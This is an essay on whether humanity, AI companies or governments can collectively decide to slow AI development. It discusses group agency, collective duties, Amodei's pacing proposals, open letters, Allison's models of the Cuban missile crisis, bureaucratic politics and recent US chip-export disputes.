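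The main objection to the idea that humanity can choose is that history follows laws. The pressure of a gas is predictable even though each molecule moves in a complicated way, and perhaps billions of free people add up to something equally mechanical. Sandberg replies that one meeting can change the world in a way that one molecule never changes the pressure of a gas. At Bretton Woods in 1944, particular people with particular ideas, and a fair number of accidents, set up the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. A critic could respond that history is just noise if small events matter so much. Sandberg answers that institutions make collective behaviour regular, and gives the Catholic Church in medieval Europe as an example.

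Both replies answer the objections they address, but neither shows that humanity chooses anything. At Bretton Woods, a group of delegates changed the course of history for everyone else, and the medieval Church, despite its reach, governed only part of the world.

Sandberg is more cautious about control. He calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because states answer to no common authority. Still, he cites treaties such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as signs that humanity may slowly be becoming an autonomous group agent. He thinks AI might speed this up by helping people coordinate.

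The world's states come fairly close to being a group agent on the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. The parties therefore meet the conditions for group agency fairly well, because they have a recognised procedure, build on their earlier decisions, and are supposed to help carry out the result even when they lose a vote. No body can bind all states to decisions about AI in this way.

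Sandberg also doubts that a market can be virtuous, even when it makes everyone richer, because nobody in it need be aiming at that result. The same should apply to vices. Suppose every AI company would prefer to go slowly but rushes for fear of the others. Each company might already be as cautious as anyone could wish, but they lack a way to enforce an agreement. An observer who called humanity reckless and prescribed more wisdom might therefore misdiagnose the problem.

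### Who made the danger?

Saying that humanity brought a danger on itself also spreads the blame evenly, which some scholars think is badly wrong. The best-known dispute is over the Anthropocene, a proposed name for an age when humans dominate the Earth's natural systems. In *The geology of mankind?* (2014), Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg argued that owners of British factories adopted coal-fired steam power for their own reasons, and that most of humanity had no part in the decision. They attribute nearly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850 to rich countries with less than a fifth of the world's people. They add that the rich can buy protection from the consequences, and that blaming the species encourages political paralysis because voters cannot change human nature.

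Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, made a similar case in *Agents of doom*, a 2021 BBC essay. He argued that a few powerful states and companies produce most of the danger of global catastrophe from nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and advanced AI.

Kemp's description seems roughly right for AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models. Their customers are somewhat involved because they help to pay for the work, but somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no say over what the company trains next. Sandberg's remark that nobody really desires climate change, and that no individual could cause it, is compatible with this, because a few organisations can produce most of a result that none of them wanted.

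The point about unequal harm applies less well to AI. A family with money can move away from a flood plain, but money is unlikely to protect anyone from human extinction. The possible gains from AI are very unequal, though. A shareholder in an AI company and a farmer in Malawi might face the same chance of dying in a catastrophe, but only the shareholder stands to become rich if things go well, so they may reasonably disagree about how much risk "we" should accept.

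If Kemp is right, advice also becomes easier to give. It is far simpler to write to five companies than to eight billion people.

### Can strangers share a duty?

Even people who accept all this may want to say that humanity has a duty to prevent catastrophe, but it is not obvious that an unorganised group can have a duty. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in an underground carriage who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could stop the attacker with little danger to themselves, and any reasonable person could see what to do. Held thought that we may hold the group responsible if it does nothing, even though it has no leader or rules.

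In Held's other example, three passers-by find a man trapped and bleeding in a collapsed building. They could free him together, but they can't agree on which of several methods to use. She thought it would be wrong to blame them for not using a particular method, but that we can blame them for failing to form a group that could choose one.

Many philosophers object that only agents can have duties, because only agents can understand a demand and decide to meet it. Stephanie Collins accepts this in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013). She argues that the passers-by have no duty as a group, but that each of them has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could do the job. Bill Wringe rejects the objection in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010). He argues that an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. For example, humanity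 as a whole could have a duty to end extreme poverty, while the demand is addressed to individual people, who can act on it.

In practice, Collins and Wringe would give us much the same instructions, since both think individuals are the ones who must act. They differ about cases where everyone does a fair share of the organising and the effort still fails. Wringe can say that humanity has left a duty unfulfilled, whereas on Collins's view humanity had no such duty.

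Slowing AI looks much more like the case of the collapsed building than that of the underground carriage, because reasonable people disagree about how to do it and whether to do it at all. So the fairest criticism of the AI companies is probably that they have not set up a way to decide together. But they may need permission to do so, since competition law can forbid rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose giving the industry an exemption, call its request for one a ruse, and propose their own way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Because the companies are commercial rivals, there is some reason to be suspicious of what they agree among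 themselves.

### A decision-maker for the world

In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what it would take for humanity to have a single point of decision. He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the main features of its domain. The agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

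If there were a singleton, "humanity has decided to pause" would have a clear meaning, because everyone would know whose decision it was, and the singleton could enforce it. But the definition of a singleton doesn't require people to share aims, or the singleton to consult them. A world dictator could pause AI, or race ahead with it, against the wishes of nearly everyone. Sandberg notes that a singleton might reduce risk very effectively and still be "profoundly unvirtuous".

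Sandberg also doubts that humanity needs a singleton to govern itself. We call people autonomous even though they have conflicting impulses, and a world with many centres of power might be autonomous in a similar way. A pause on AI would require much less than world government. It would need a body that could enforce decisions about AI in every country able to build the most capable systems. This would still be a large transfer of power, and anyone who calls for humanity to pause should be ready to say whether they want it.

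### Amodei's "we"

In Amodei's September essay, the "we" who must "slow the pace" are Anthropic and its competitors. In the next sentence he writes that "we must make wise use of the time we gain", and this "we" is harder to identify. The companies could use the time for research on making AI systems safe. But Amodei also wants time for public deliberation, which companies can't do on the public's behalf.

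The plan that follows is more careful, because each of its three steps names who would act. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, the US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. When Amodei published the plan, only the first step was one that an existing group could simply decide to take.

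*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the same weekend. Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" and then says of the evaluators that "we will do the same." The first "we" is the whole field, so the statement commits nobody in particular. The second is OpenAI, so anyone can check later whether the evaluators arrived.

Stephen Downes, in a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's reason for not slowing down by itself, which is that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic is unable to pause. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, conflated the two claims on television in June 2026, when he said that "the car we're driving" had a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026). The car could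 be Anthropic, which does have a brake because its managers can delay a training run, or it could be the whole industry, which Clark doesn't control.

In the November essay, Amodei moves between groups even faster.

| What Amodei writes | Who "we" is | Could they do it? |
|---|---|---|
| "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" | Anthropic | Yes, by halting its own work |
| "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" | Democratic governments, above all the US | In part: they can restrict exports of chips but do not control research abroad |
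| "we need to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down" | All the leading developers | Only through an agreement or a law |
| "Whether we lose control of a model" | Perhaps everyone | Mostly a matter for the model's developer |

The first two quotations come from a single sentence, in which Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible". He then says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe. These claims are consistent, because one company can stop even if the world can't. But a reader who doesn't separate the company from the world could easily see a contradiction, or take the difficulty of a worldwide halt as a reason why Anthropic has no choice.

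Amodei's legislative proposals make it much clearer who should act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills that Amodei wants passed. Amodei also says a federal law should set a minimum and leave the states free to go further in most areas, so the "we" who regulate AI would include fifty state legislatures as well as Congress. His summary of the September plan has also changed a little. The second step was originally for companies to coordinate with government support. He now describes it as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together. This gives a larger role to governments, which can compel companies to act.

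Amodei describes a kind of influence that needs no "we". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles Grace's examples of coordination without a central decision. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as to copy its safety practices.

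The media scholar Dave Karpf objects for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he thinks the AI industry should not regulate itself, however sincere Amodei may be. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors. A company that invites its own inspectors can change its mind when they become inconvenient. The September essay did call on governments to require evaluators at the other companies, and the November essay makes them a principle for legislation, so Amodei and Karpf are closer on this than they first appear. But Karpf's objection about authority still applies, because nobody elected the companies to set the pace for everybody, even if they could.

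### Two open letters

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time", and that "the world" lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately, which leaves it rather vague who would act. Their request is far more specific. "We" are the signatories, who ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The government could do this, since supporting research on how to slow AI is much easier than slowing it. But the signatories don't say which part of the government should act. Congress could approve funding and the president could open talks, and a letter to both gives each some excuse to wait for the other.

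The signatories include Amodei, four of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have a good deal of influence over how fast their companies go. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports another objection, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. The signatories write in the letter that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This explains why they want help with a slowdown across the industry, but not why their companies should wait for the government before working out how one would operate. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says in a comment beside the letter that he would like the companies to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily.

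The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, has far more signatures and a much less specific request. As reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, it begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Here too, "we" are the signatories, who can call for a prohibition. But they don't say who should impose it, and no existing body could impose it on every country. They also don't say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or which public has to be persuaded. Americans might be ready to lift the ban while Indians still opposed lifting it.

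This vagueness probably helped the statement spread. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A version that gave the power to the United Nations, or to the US president, would surely have lost some of them. On Collins's account of duty, learning that so many people agree could be a sensible early step towards organising a group that can act. The next step would be to say which legislatures or treaty body should impose the ban, and some signatories would probably not sign a statement that specific.

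## How do governments reach decisions?

A demand addressed to "the US government" is at least directed at a body that can make binding decisions. But a government also consists of departments with their own budgets, information and habits, under leaders who can attend to only a few matters a day. Much of the debate about how much this affects what governments do goes back to the political scientist Graham Allison, who in 1969 explained a single event three times, using a different model of government for each explanation. He expanded the work into a book in 1971 and revised it with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999.

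Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and eight days later President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October. The crisis is a hard case for anyone who doubts that governments act like single people, because a few men made the main American decisions together, under threat of nuclear war.

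### Three ways to explain a move

Allison asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen that hides the players. Most of us would assume that one person is moving the pieces and trying to win. After several games, we might suspect that a loose alliance of departments is playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine. Or we might suspect that several people are bargaining over every move, and that the team loses a knight and gains nothing in return because the loss makes one player's rook more important.

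| Model | What a government's action is | What an analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | A choice by one decision-maker | The goal that the action served best |
| Organisational process | The output of agencies following routines | What the agencies were already doing or equipped to do |
| Bureaucratic politics | The result of bargaining among officials | Who took part, what each wanted and how much power each had |

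The rational actor model treats the state as a unitary actor. It relies on all four assumptions behind treating a group as a single agent: one set of aims, shared information, one point of decision and reliable execution. In the organisational process model, the assumptions about information and execution are the weak ones. Leaders rely on what their agencies report and choose among things those agencies already know how to do. Allison's example is Tsar Nicholas II in 1914, who could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it, because the army had no workable routine for mobilising part of it. On this model, the best simple forecast is that an organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it does today.

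The bureaucratic politics model drops the assumptions that officials share the same aims and that a government decides at a single point. Officials want different things, partly because of the jobs they hold, and the government may end up doing something that none of them intended. Allison described the link between job and opinion with a borrowed maxim, "where you stand depends on where you sit." When Congress examined the B-36 in 1949, officials predictably sided with their own services. An admiral called the bomber a bad gamble with national security, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised its power to destroy distant targets.

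Allison thought that the choice of model had already affected forecasts. In the 1950s American analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union needed and wrongly predicted a large fleet of long-range bombers, and later a rapid build-up of intercontinental missiles. Allison noted that the air force was weak within the Soviet military, and that until 1960 the missiles belonged to the ground forces, which were preoccupied with Europe. The errors are fairly good evidence against the single-actor model, because the forecasts were on record before the facts came in, but weaker evidence for the organisational model, because Allison supplied that explanation afterwards.

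### Why did Khrushchev send the missiles?

Analysts who used the rational actor model looked for a Soviet goal that would explain the details of the missile deployment in Cuba. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush concluded in 1965 that the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. They argued that if it had only wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, a smaller number of medium-range missiles would have been enough, and it would have had no reason to add longer-range ones, which cost more and were easier to spot.

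The organisational process model helps explain the choice of weapon. Because the ground forces cared mostly about Europe, the Soviet Union had more medium-range missiles than it could use there, and few that could reach America from Soviet soil. Moving some of the surplus to Cuba was a quick way to put American cities within range.

Records that have come out since 1971 point mainly to Khrushchev as the source of the plan to put missiles in Cuba. He came up with it in the spring of 1962 and pushed it through the Communist Party's ruling committee, although his colleague Anastas Mikoyan had doubts. Anyone who favours bureaucratic politics would instead expect a bargain, with soldiers, diplomats and friends of Cuba backing the plan for different reasons. Allison could only speculate about this in 1971 because the Soviet archives were closed. Allison and Zelikow (1999), in *Essence of Decision*,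 weigh four possible aims for Khrushchev: defending Cuba, gaining ground in the Cold War, adding to Soviet missile power and getting his way over Berlin. They give most weight to the last two. In the preface they acknowledge that new evidence had shown several explanations in the first edition to be incorrect.

So the single-actor model explains this puzzle fairly well, provided the actor is Khrushchev and not "the Soviet Union". A forecaster who studied Soviet interests but overlooked Khrushchev's willingness to take risks could easily have failed to predict the deployment. The heads of the American intelligence agencies did fail to predict it: on 19 September 1962 they approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Studying organisational routines would not have helped them. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles abroad,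 so a forecast based on past behaviour would also have been wrong.

### Why did nobody hide the launch sites?

The Soviet military shipped the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built launch sites that a spy plane could easily photograph. This is hard to explain as one person's plan unless that person wanted the Americans to find the missiles, as some analysts suggested Khrushchev did. Allison's explanation was that the construction crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had no need for camouflage. American analysts recognised the layout because they had seen it in photographs of the Soviet Union.

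Soviet participants later confirmed that Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles secret until they were ready. They also said that a mission led by Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, had visited Cuba and wrongly reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. The trees gave poor cover to missiles some twenty metres long, and the crews discovered this while working to a tight deadline.

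The organisational process model works best in cases like this. Everyone on the Soviet side apparently wanted secrecy, so we don't need factions to explain why the government failed to achieve it. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) shows why such cases need a separate category. It sorts models of government by the number of decision-makers, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. Perfectly rational officials with identical goals can still fail to coordinate if each sees a different part of the situation and their reports are unreliable. A government united in its aims will therefore not necessarily behave like a single agent.

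### Why did Kennedy choose a blockade?

Kennedy called together about fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom, who considered six responses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites and a blockade. The choice of a blockade is easy to explain as one person's reasoning. Doing nothing would have made American warnings worthless. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have led to an attack on Berlin. A blockade was forceful but reversible, took place in waters where the US Navy was much stronger, and left the next move to Khrushchev.

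Allison's organisational account explains why some options looked better or worse than they were. An interagency committee decided on 4 October to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly it, and the flight that found the missiles didn't take place until 14 October. Allison thought a further two-week delay would have made a blockade pointless, because all the missiles would have arrived. When the ExCom asked for a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone, the Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 flights against airfields, storage depots and artillery as well as missile sites. Its manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so its commanders would not promise to destroy them all. Moving and reassembling a missile actually took six days, but officials didn't establish this until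 the following week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

In the third account, the blockade won because of who supported it. Kennedy at first wanted an air strike. He had publicly promised, shortly before congressional elections, to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, so he could hardly do nothing. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then argued for a blockade, and Kennedy's brother Robert and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined him. These were the advisers the president trusted most, and several of the people pressing for a strike were not among them.

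*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) disputes much of this. An engine failure and bad weather caused about half of the ten-day delay. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, so it served mainly as a signal of resolve, which Kennedy could have sent two weeks later. He also had reasons to reject the air strike whatever the Air Force told him. A surprise attack would have looked like Pearl Harbor, the military had misled him before the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and he could still bomb the sites if a blockade failed.

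Kennedy had secretly recorded the meetings, and transcripts appeared in 1997. They confirm that he leaned towards an air strike at first, but they complicate the story of the peaceable coalition. Allison had described Robert Kennedy as looking for an alternative to an air strike from the outset, yet on the first day he wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify an attack. Krasner's explanation of the president's choice seems better than Allison's, but Allison's account still helps explain why the limited strike, which several members wanted to discuss, hardly got a proper hearing in the first week.

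### Orders that nobody disobeyed

The most famous story about bureaucracy in the Cuban missile crisis turned out to be wrong. Allison's original account said that Kennedy had ordered the removal of US nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, from Turkey well before the crisis, and was angry to learn in October that they were still there. Readers took this as proof that officials could ignore a president on a matter of life and death. Historians who later went through the files found that Kennedy had asked in August 1962 what could be done to get the Jupiters out of Turkey, but they found no order to remove them. The officials had been slow to act on a wish, which is much less alarming than ignoring an order.

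The Jupiters were also part of the settlement. On 27 October Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would leave Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the offer secret. Only some members of the ExCom knew. The ExCom, whose internal bargaining was supposed to explain American policy, therefore had no part as a committee in one of the most important bargains of the crisis. The president was the pivotal decision-maker on this matter. For years afterwards, people who didn't know about the offer believed that "America" had won by standing firm, and they drew lessons from that.

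Allison also suspected the Navy of disobeying Kennedy. According to published accounts, Kennedy had ordered the blockade line moved closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison worked out from when and where ships met that the line had not moved. Researchers who later studied naval records found no sign that the Navy had defied such an order.

There were real failures of control, however. On 27 October Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Generals there had decided to fire without asking Moscow, but some of Kennedy's advisers assumed that the Kremlin was escalating. The ExCom had agreed beforehand to bomb the responsible site if this happened, but Kennedy held back. The same day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships were forcing Soviet submarines to the surface. Krasner thinks that Allison exaggerates the power of bureaucracies over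 policy, but finds him more convincing on how governments carry policy out. If a leader who follows a matter almost hour by hour can't fully control it, a forecaster should not treat every act of a ship or a squadron as a decision by the state.

### How officials shape choices

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under President Lyndon Johnson, portrays officials in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) as mostly sincere. They come to believe that what is good for their organisation is good for the country, and fight for it on those grounds. Halperin and Allison wrote in a 1972 article that an organisation's health depends on "maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities" (quoted in Clayton, *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Clayton notes how closely this resembles the realist picture of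 states, which seek power in order to survive. The danger is that an analyst who replaces "the US wants" with "the Pentagon wants" will still be assuming a single actor, even though the Pentagon contains an army, a navy and an air force that compete for money.

An official can influence a decision before the leader makes it by choosing which facts to report, or by offering three options, two of them plainly absurd. After the decision, officials can delay, follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose, or ask the leader to reconsider. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed until you are exhausted and then finding it just as it was before.

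Halperin's main case is Johnson's decision in 1967 to build a defence against ballistic missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a large system to stop Soviet missiles. McNamara wanted none, because he thought the Soviet Union would build more missiles to overwhelm it. Johnson didn't want to break with either. In September McNamara gave a speech that explained at length why a defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, and announced near the end that the US would build a small one against China. The Joint Chiefs could treat the small system as the first stage of the large one. The speech makes sense as a compromise, but it would have baffled foreign readers who took it as a single actor's reasoning.

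### Delegation and its problems

Economists describe this difficulty more generally as a principal-agent problem. The president is the principal and the officials are agents, like a homeowner and an estate agent. Allison and Zelikow added the problem to their account of bureaucratic politics in the 1999 edition. In one form, hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, as when the Air Force knows how accurate its bombing is. In the other, hidden action, the principal can't see what the agent does, as when a captain at sea decides how roughly to treat a submarine. Either would be harmless if the two wanted exactly the same thing and the agent were competent. If the principal could see everything, the principal would notice any disagreement at once and could dismiss the agent.

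Principals therefore try to choose agents who share their aims, reward them for measurable results, and check up on them. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee government agencies. With "police patrols", it inspects a sample of an agency's work through audits, hearings and site visits. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens, companies and pressure groups the right to see documents, complain and sue, and then looks into their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that people who accuse Congress of neglecting oversight are counting only the patrols. Alarms take less of legislators' time and direct them to problems that voters care about.

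Alarms work only if somebody outside the agency notices the harm and has a way to report it. That is plausible for a department that pays pensions, but much less so for a spy agency or a secret weapons programme, where the people affected may live abroad or never learn what happened. Such agencies need regular inspection by people with access to secrets, and the inspectors may come to depend on the agency for their information. So a government may control its pension office much more tightly than its navy, and a forecaster has more reason to trust a sentence beginning "the government will" when it is about pensions.

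### Does the model excuse presidents?

Krasner objects more broadly that Allison makes presidents look weaker than they are. A president chooses the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear, and can shrink an agency's budget or give its work to somebody else. Robert Kennedy's post as attorney general gave him no claim to a say in a missile crisis, but he took part because his brother wanted him there. Large departures from routine are also hard to explain if agencies mostly repeat themselves. One example is Richard Nixon's trip to Beijing in 1972, the year Krasner was writing, after decades of American hostility to Communist China.

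Krasner also thought the model was bad for democracy. If nobody can control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish the person in charge. He noticed that some of Johnson's and Kennedy's admirers explained the Vietnam War this way, and suspected that leaders would prefer to seem "ineffectual rather than evil".

Much of what Krasner says fits the theory of delegation, in which a principal manages agents by choosing loyal people and controlling their budgets. But these methods need the president's attention, and Krasner grants that bureaucratic interests can be decisive where it is missing. He adds that presidents' values determine what they attend to. That seems too strong, since events also take up a president's time. Snyder collected the issues raised at presidential meetings of the National Security Council from 1947 to 1993 and found that presidents dealt with fewer other security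 issues during crises. So a president who ignores a weapons programme during a war may still care about it a great deal.

Voters can punish a president for failing to supervise a department as well as for giving it a wicked order. Krasner's warning about leaders escaping responsibility still applies to politicians who treat "the bureaucracy" as something they can't control.

### Can the models be wrong?

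Robert Art, in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy* (1973), doubted that officials' jobs reveal much about their views. Senior officials often share assumptions formed by the same historical experiences, and these can shape their views more than the departments they run. Allison had allowed for this by saying that people bring "baggage" to their positions. But an analyst can then attribute a general's hawkish views to his job and dovish views to his baggage, so neither would count as evidence against the theory.

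In *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992), David Welch reviewed two decades of work and found little support for a strong link between officials' positions and the policies they preferred, including in the missile crisis. McNamara, as secretary of defence, was in charge of the bombers but argued against using them. Dean Acheson, who called for an air strike, held no government post that could explain his opinion. Krasner gives a similar example from Vietnam, where in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defence argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military.

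Bendor and Hammond argue that it is often unclear what Allison's models assume, and that many of the predictions don't follow from the assumptions. The organisational process and bureaucratic politics models overlap so much that both could belong in the same category of Bendor and Hammond's classification, the one with many imperfectly rational officials whose goals conflict. Allison is also wrong to infer, in the organisational process model, that behaviour is predictable because routines are simple. A few simple rules applied one after another to changing circumstances can produce very complicated behaviour.

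They are just as critical of Allison's rational actor. It has complete information and hardly has to think about what its opponents will do, although uncertainty about rivals is central to international politics. Allison's comparison was therefore unfair to the single-actor model. An actor that is unsure of its rival's intentions may bluff, wait or choose a middle course, so Kennedy's blockade seems to need less of a bureaucratic explanation.

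Allison can reply that the 1969 accounts were meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. The 1999 edition also drew on game theory, psychology and newer research on organisations. Barton Bernstein, reviewing that edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concluded that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the earlier edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Despite their criticisms, Bendor and Hammond credit Allison with making rival explanations explicit enough to compare, which few earlier writers on bureaucracy and foreign policy had done.

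### Testing whether position matters

Edward Rhodes tested the claim statistically in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994). Most US Navy officers belong to the aviation, surface ship or submarine community, and the three compete for money. The Navy's top officer comes from one of them. If loyalty to one's own branch drives policy, the Navy should spend more on aircraft and carriers under an aviator, and more on submarines under a submariner. Rhodes compared spending under successive chiefs and found no such pattern. Prevailing ideas about what a navy is for explained the spending better.

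This result is awkward for bureaucratic politics, because Allison had named budgets and procurement as the subjects on which an official's post should best predict their views. It doesn't quite test the maxim, though, because the chiefs all held the same post and differed in where they had served before. A defender could say that a submariner who takes charge of the Navy starts to think like the head of the whole Navy, as the maxim predicts. But if so, many accounts of military politics are wrong to suppose that people carry the interests of their old branch with them to the top.

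Robert Schub, in *Informing the Leader* (2022), suggests that advisers' positions in government affect what they know more than what they want. Leaders short of time rely on departments to gather information, and the departments specialise, some in an adversary's political attributes, such as how much a government cares about an island, and others in military ones, such as how many aircraft it has. Political attributes are harder to judge, so the advisers who report on them should sound less certain. Schub tested this on more than 5,400 texts from American crises of the Cold War, from the Taiwan Strait under Eisenhower to the fall of Saigon under Ford, using close reading and automated text analysis to measure each adviser's contribution. Advisers' positions affected both the information they provided and how much uncertainty they expressed about it.

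If Schub is right, a president can get a distorted picture even when all the advisers want the same outcome and report honestly. A president who hears mostly from the defence department will learn a lot about the enemy's tanks, and may feel surer of the whole situation than the evidence warrants. Replacing the secretary of defence would not fix this, because the next one would rely on the same staff.

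Advisers' personal leanings matter as well. *The Role of Advisors*, by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, describes how advisers influence a leader by giving counsel, controlling the agenda and applying political pressure. The same researchers also assembled records of 2,685 discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was. Aggressive policies became more likely as hawks came to dominate a discussion, even allowing for the president's own disposition. This counts against the strongest version of Krasner's view, in which advisers merely reflect the president who chose them. It doesn't refute him, because a president already inclined to use force in a particular dispute may invite more hawks.

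Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) also examines how the arrangement of advisers affects a leader's judgement, using data from many countries and case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the US. Jost argues that leaders often start disastrous conflicts because they fail to put together what their own officials know or could easily find out. Leaders do best when departments have regular access to them and can see and challenge one another's information. They do worse when each department reports separately, and worst when they shut the departments out. The examples in *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview about the book, include Mao Zedong in China's border conflicts, Deng Xiaoping in the 1979 war with Vietnam and Lyndon Johnson in the Vietnam War, who each gradually cut himself off from his own sources of information.

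Jost argues that leaders put up with bad information because well-informed departments that talk to each other are also better able to move against them, so an insecure ruler may prefer to be ignorant. This makes the statistical evidence harder to interpret, since rulers who feel safe enough to build good advisory systems may be more careful about war for other reasons. It also challenges the idea that a government firmly controlled by one man comes closest to being a rational actor. Such a government may have a single set of aims and one clear decision-maker, and still act on beliefs that many of its officials know to be false.

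"Where you stand depends on where you sit" is therefore only partly true. An official's job is a fair guide to which facts they will notice, and it probably still helps predict who will defend a department's budget in public. It is a poor guide to who will favour bombing; an official's past record and relationship with the leader are more useful for that. In October 1962, a forecaster who knew only the job titles would have wrongly expected McNamara, the defence secretary, to argue for bombing Cuba.

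## How have divisions inside the US and Chinese governments shaped AI policy?

Between April 2025 and November 2026 the US government restricted the sale of AI chips to China, allowed it, and then argued about restricting it again. It also forced an American company to take its best models offline and considered banning Chinese models. These decisions are hard to explain as the plan of a single actor. They make more sense once we know which officials wanted what, although many of the people who describe the disputes do so anonymously.

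### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. In early April 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to stop Nvidia from selling Chinese customers its H20 chip, which Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. Officials dropped the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. According to OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025), it was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump there. Fortune (2025) linked the decision to Huang's promise of $500 billion of investment in American data centres.

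About a week later the White House restricted the H20 after all. Nvidia put the cost at $5.5 billion, and Huang and other technology executives lobbied Trump to relent, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July Huang met Trump, and Nvidia said it could now get licences to sell the chip. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

Officials defended both restricting and allowing technology exports to China as ways to stay ahead of it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April 2025 that the US should keep its best technology out of Chinese hands. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took the opposite view in July, when he argued that China's continued reliance on American products was useful. "We want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack," he said (Axios, *White House loosens export control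 grip*, 2025). A forecaster who knew only that the US wanted to beat China could not have predicted which view would prevail.

The dispute returned in November 2026, mainly over whether Chinese companies could get around the export rules by using Nvidia chips remotely. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia three times and that Lutnick had stalled them, even after a confrontation in the Oval Office. Lutnick's Commerce Department writes and enforces the export rules, so he could hold up the curbs for a while by doing nothing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had no such power and criticised the Commerce Department in public instead.

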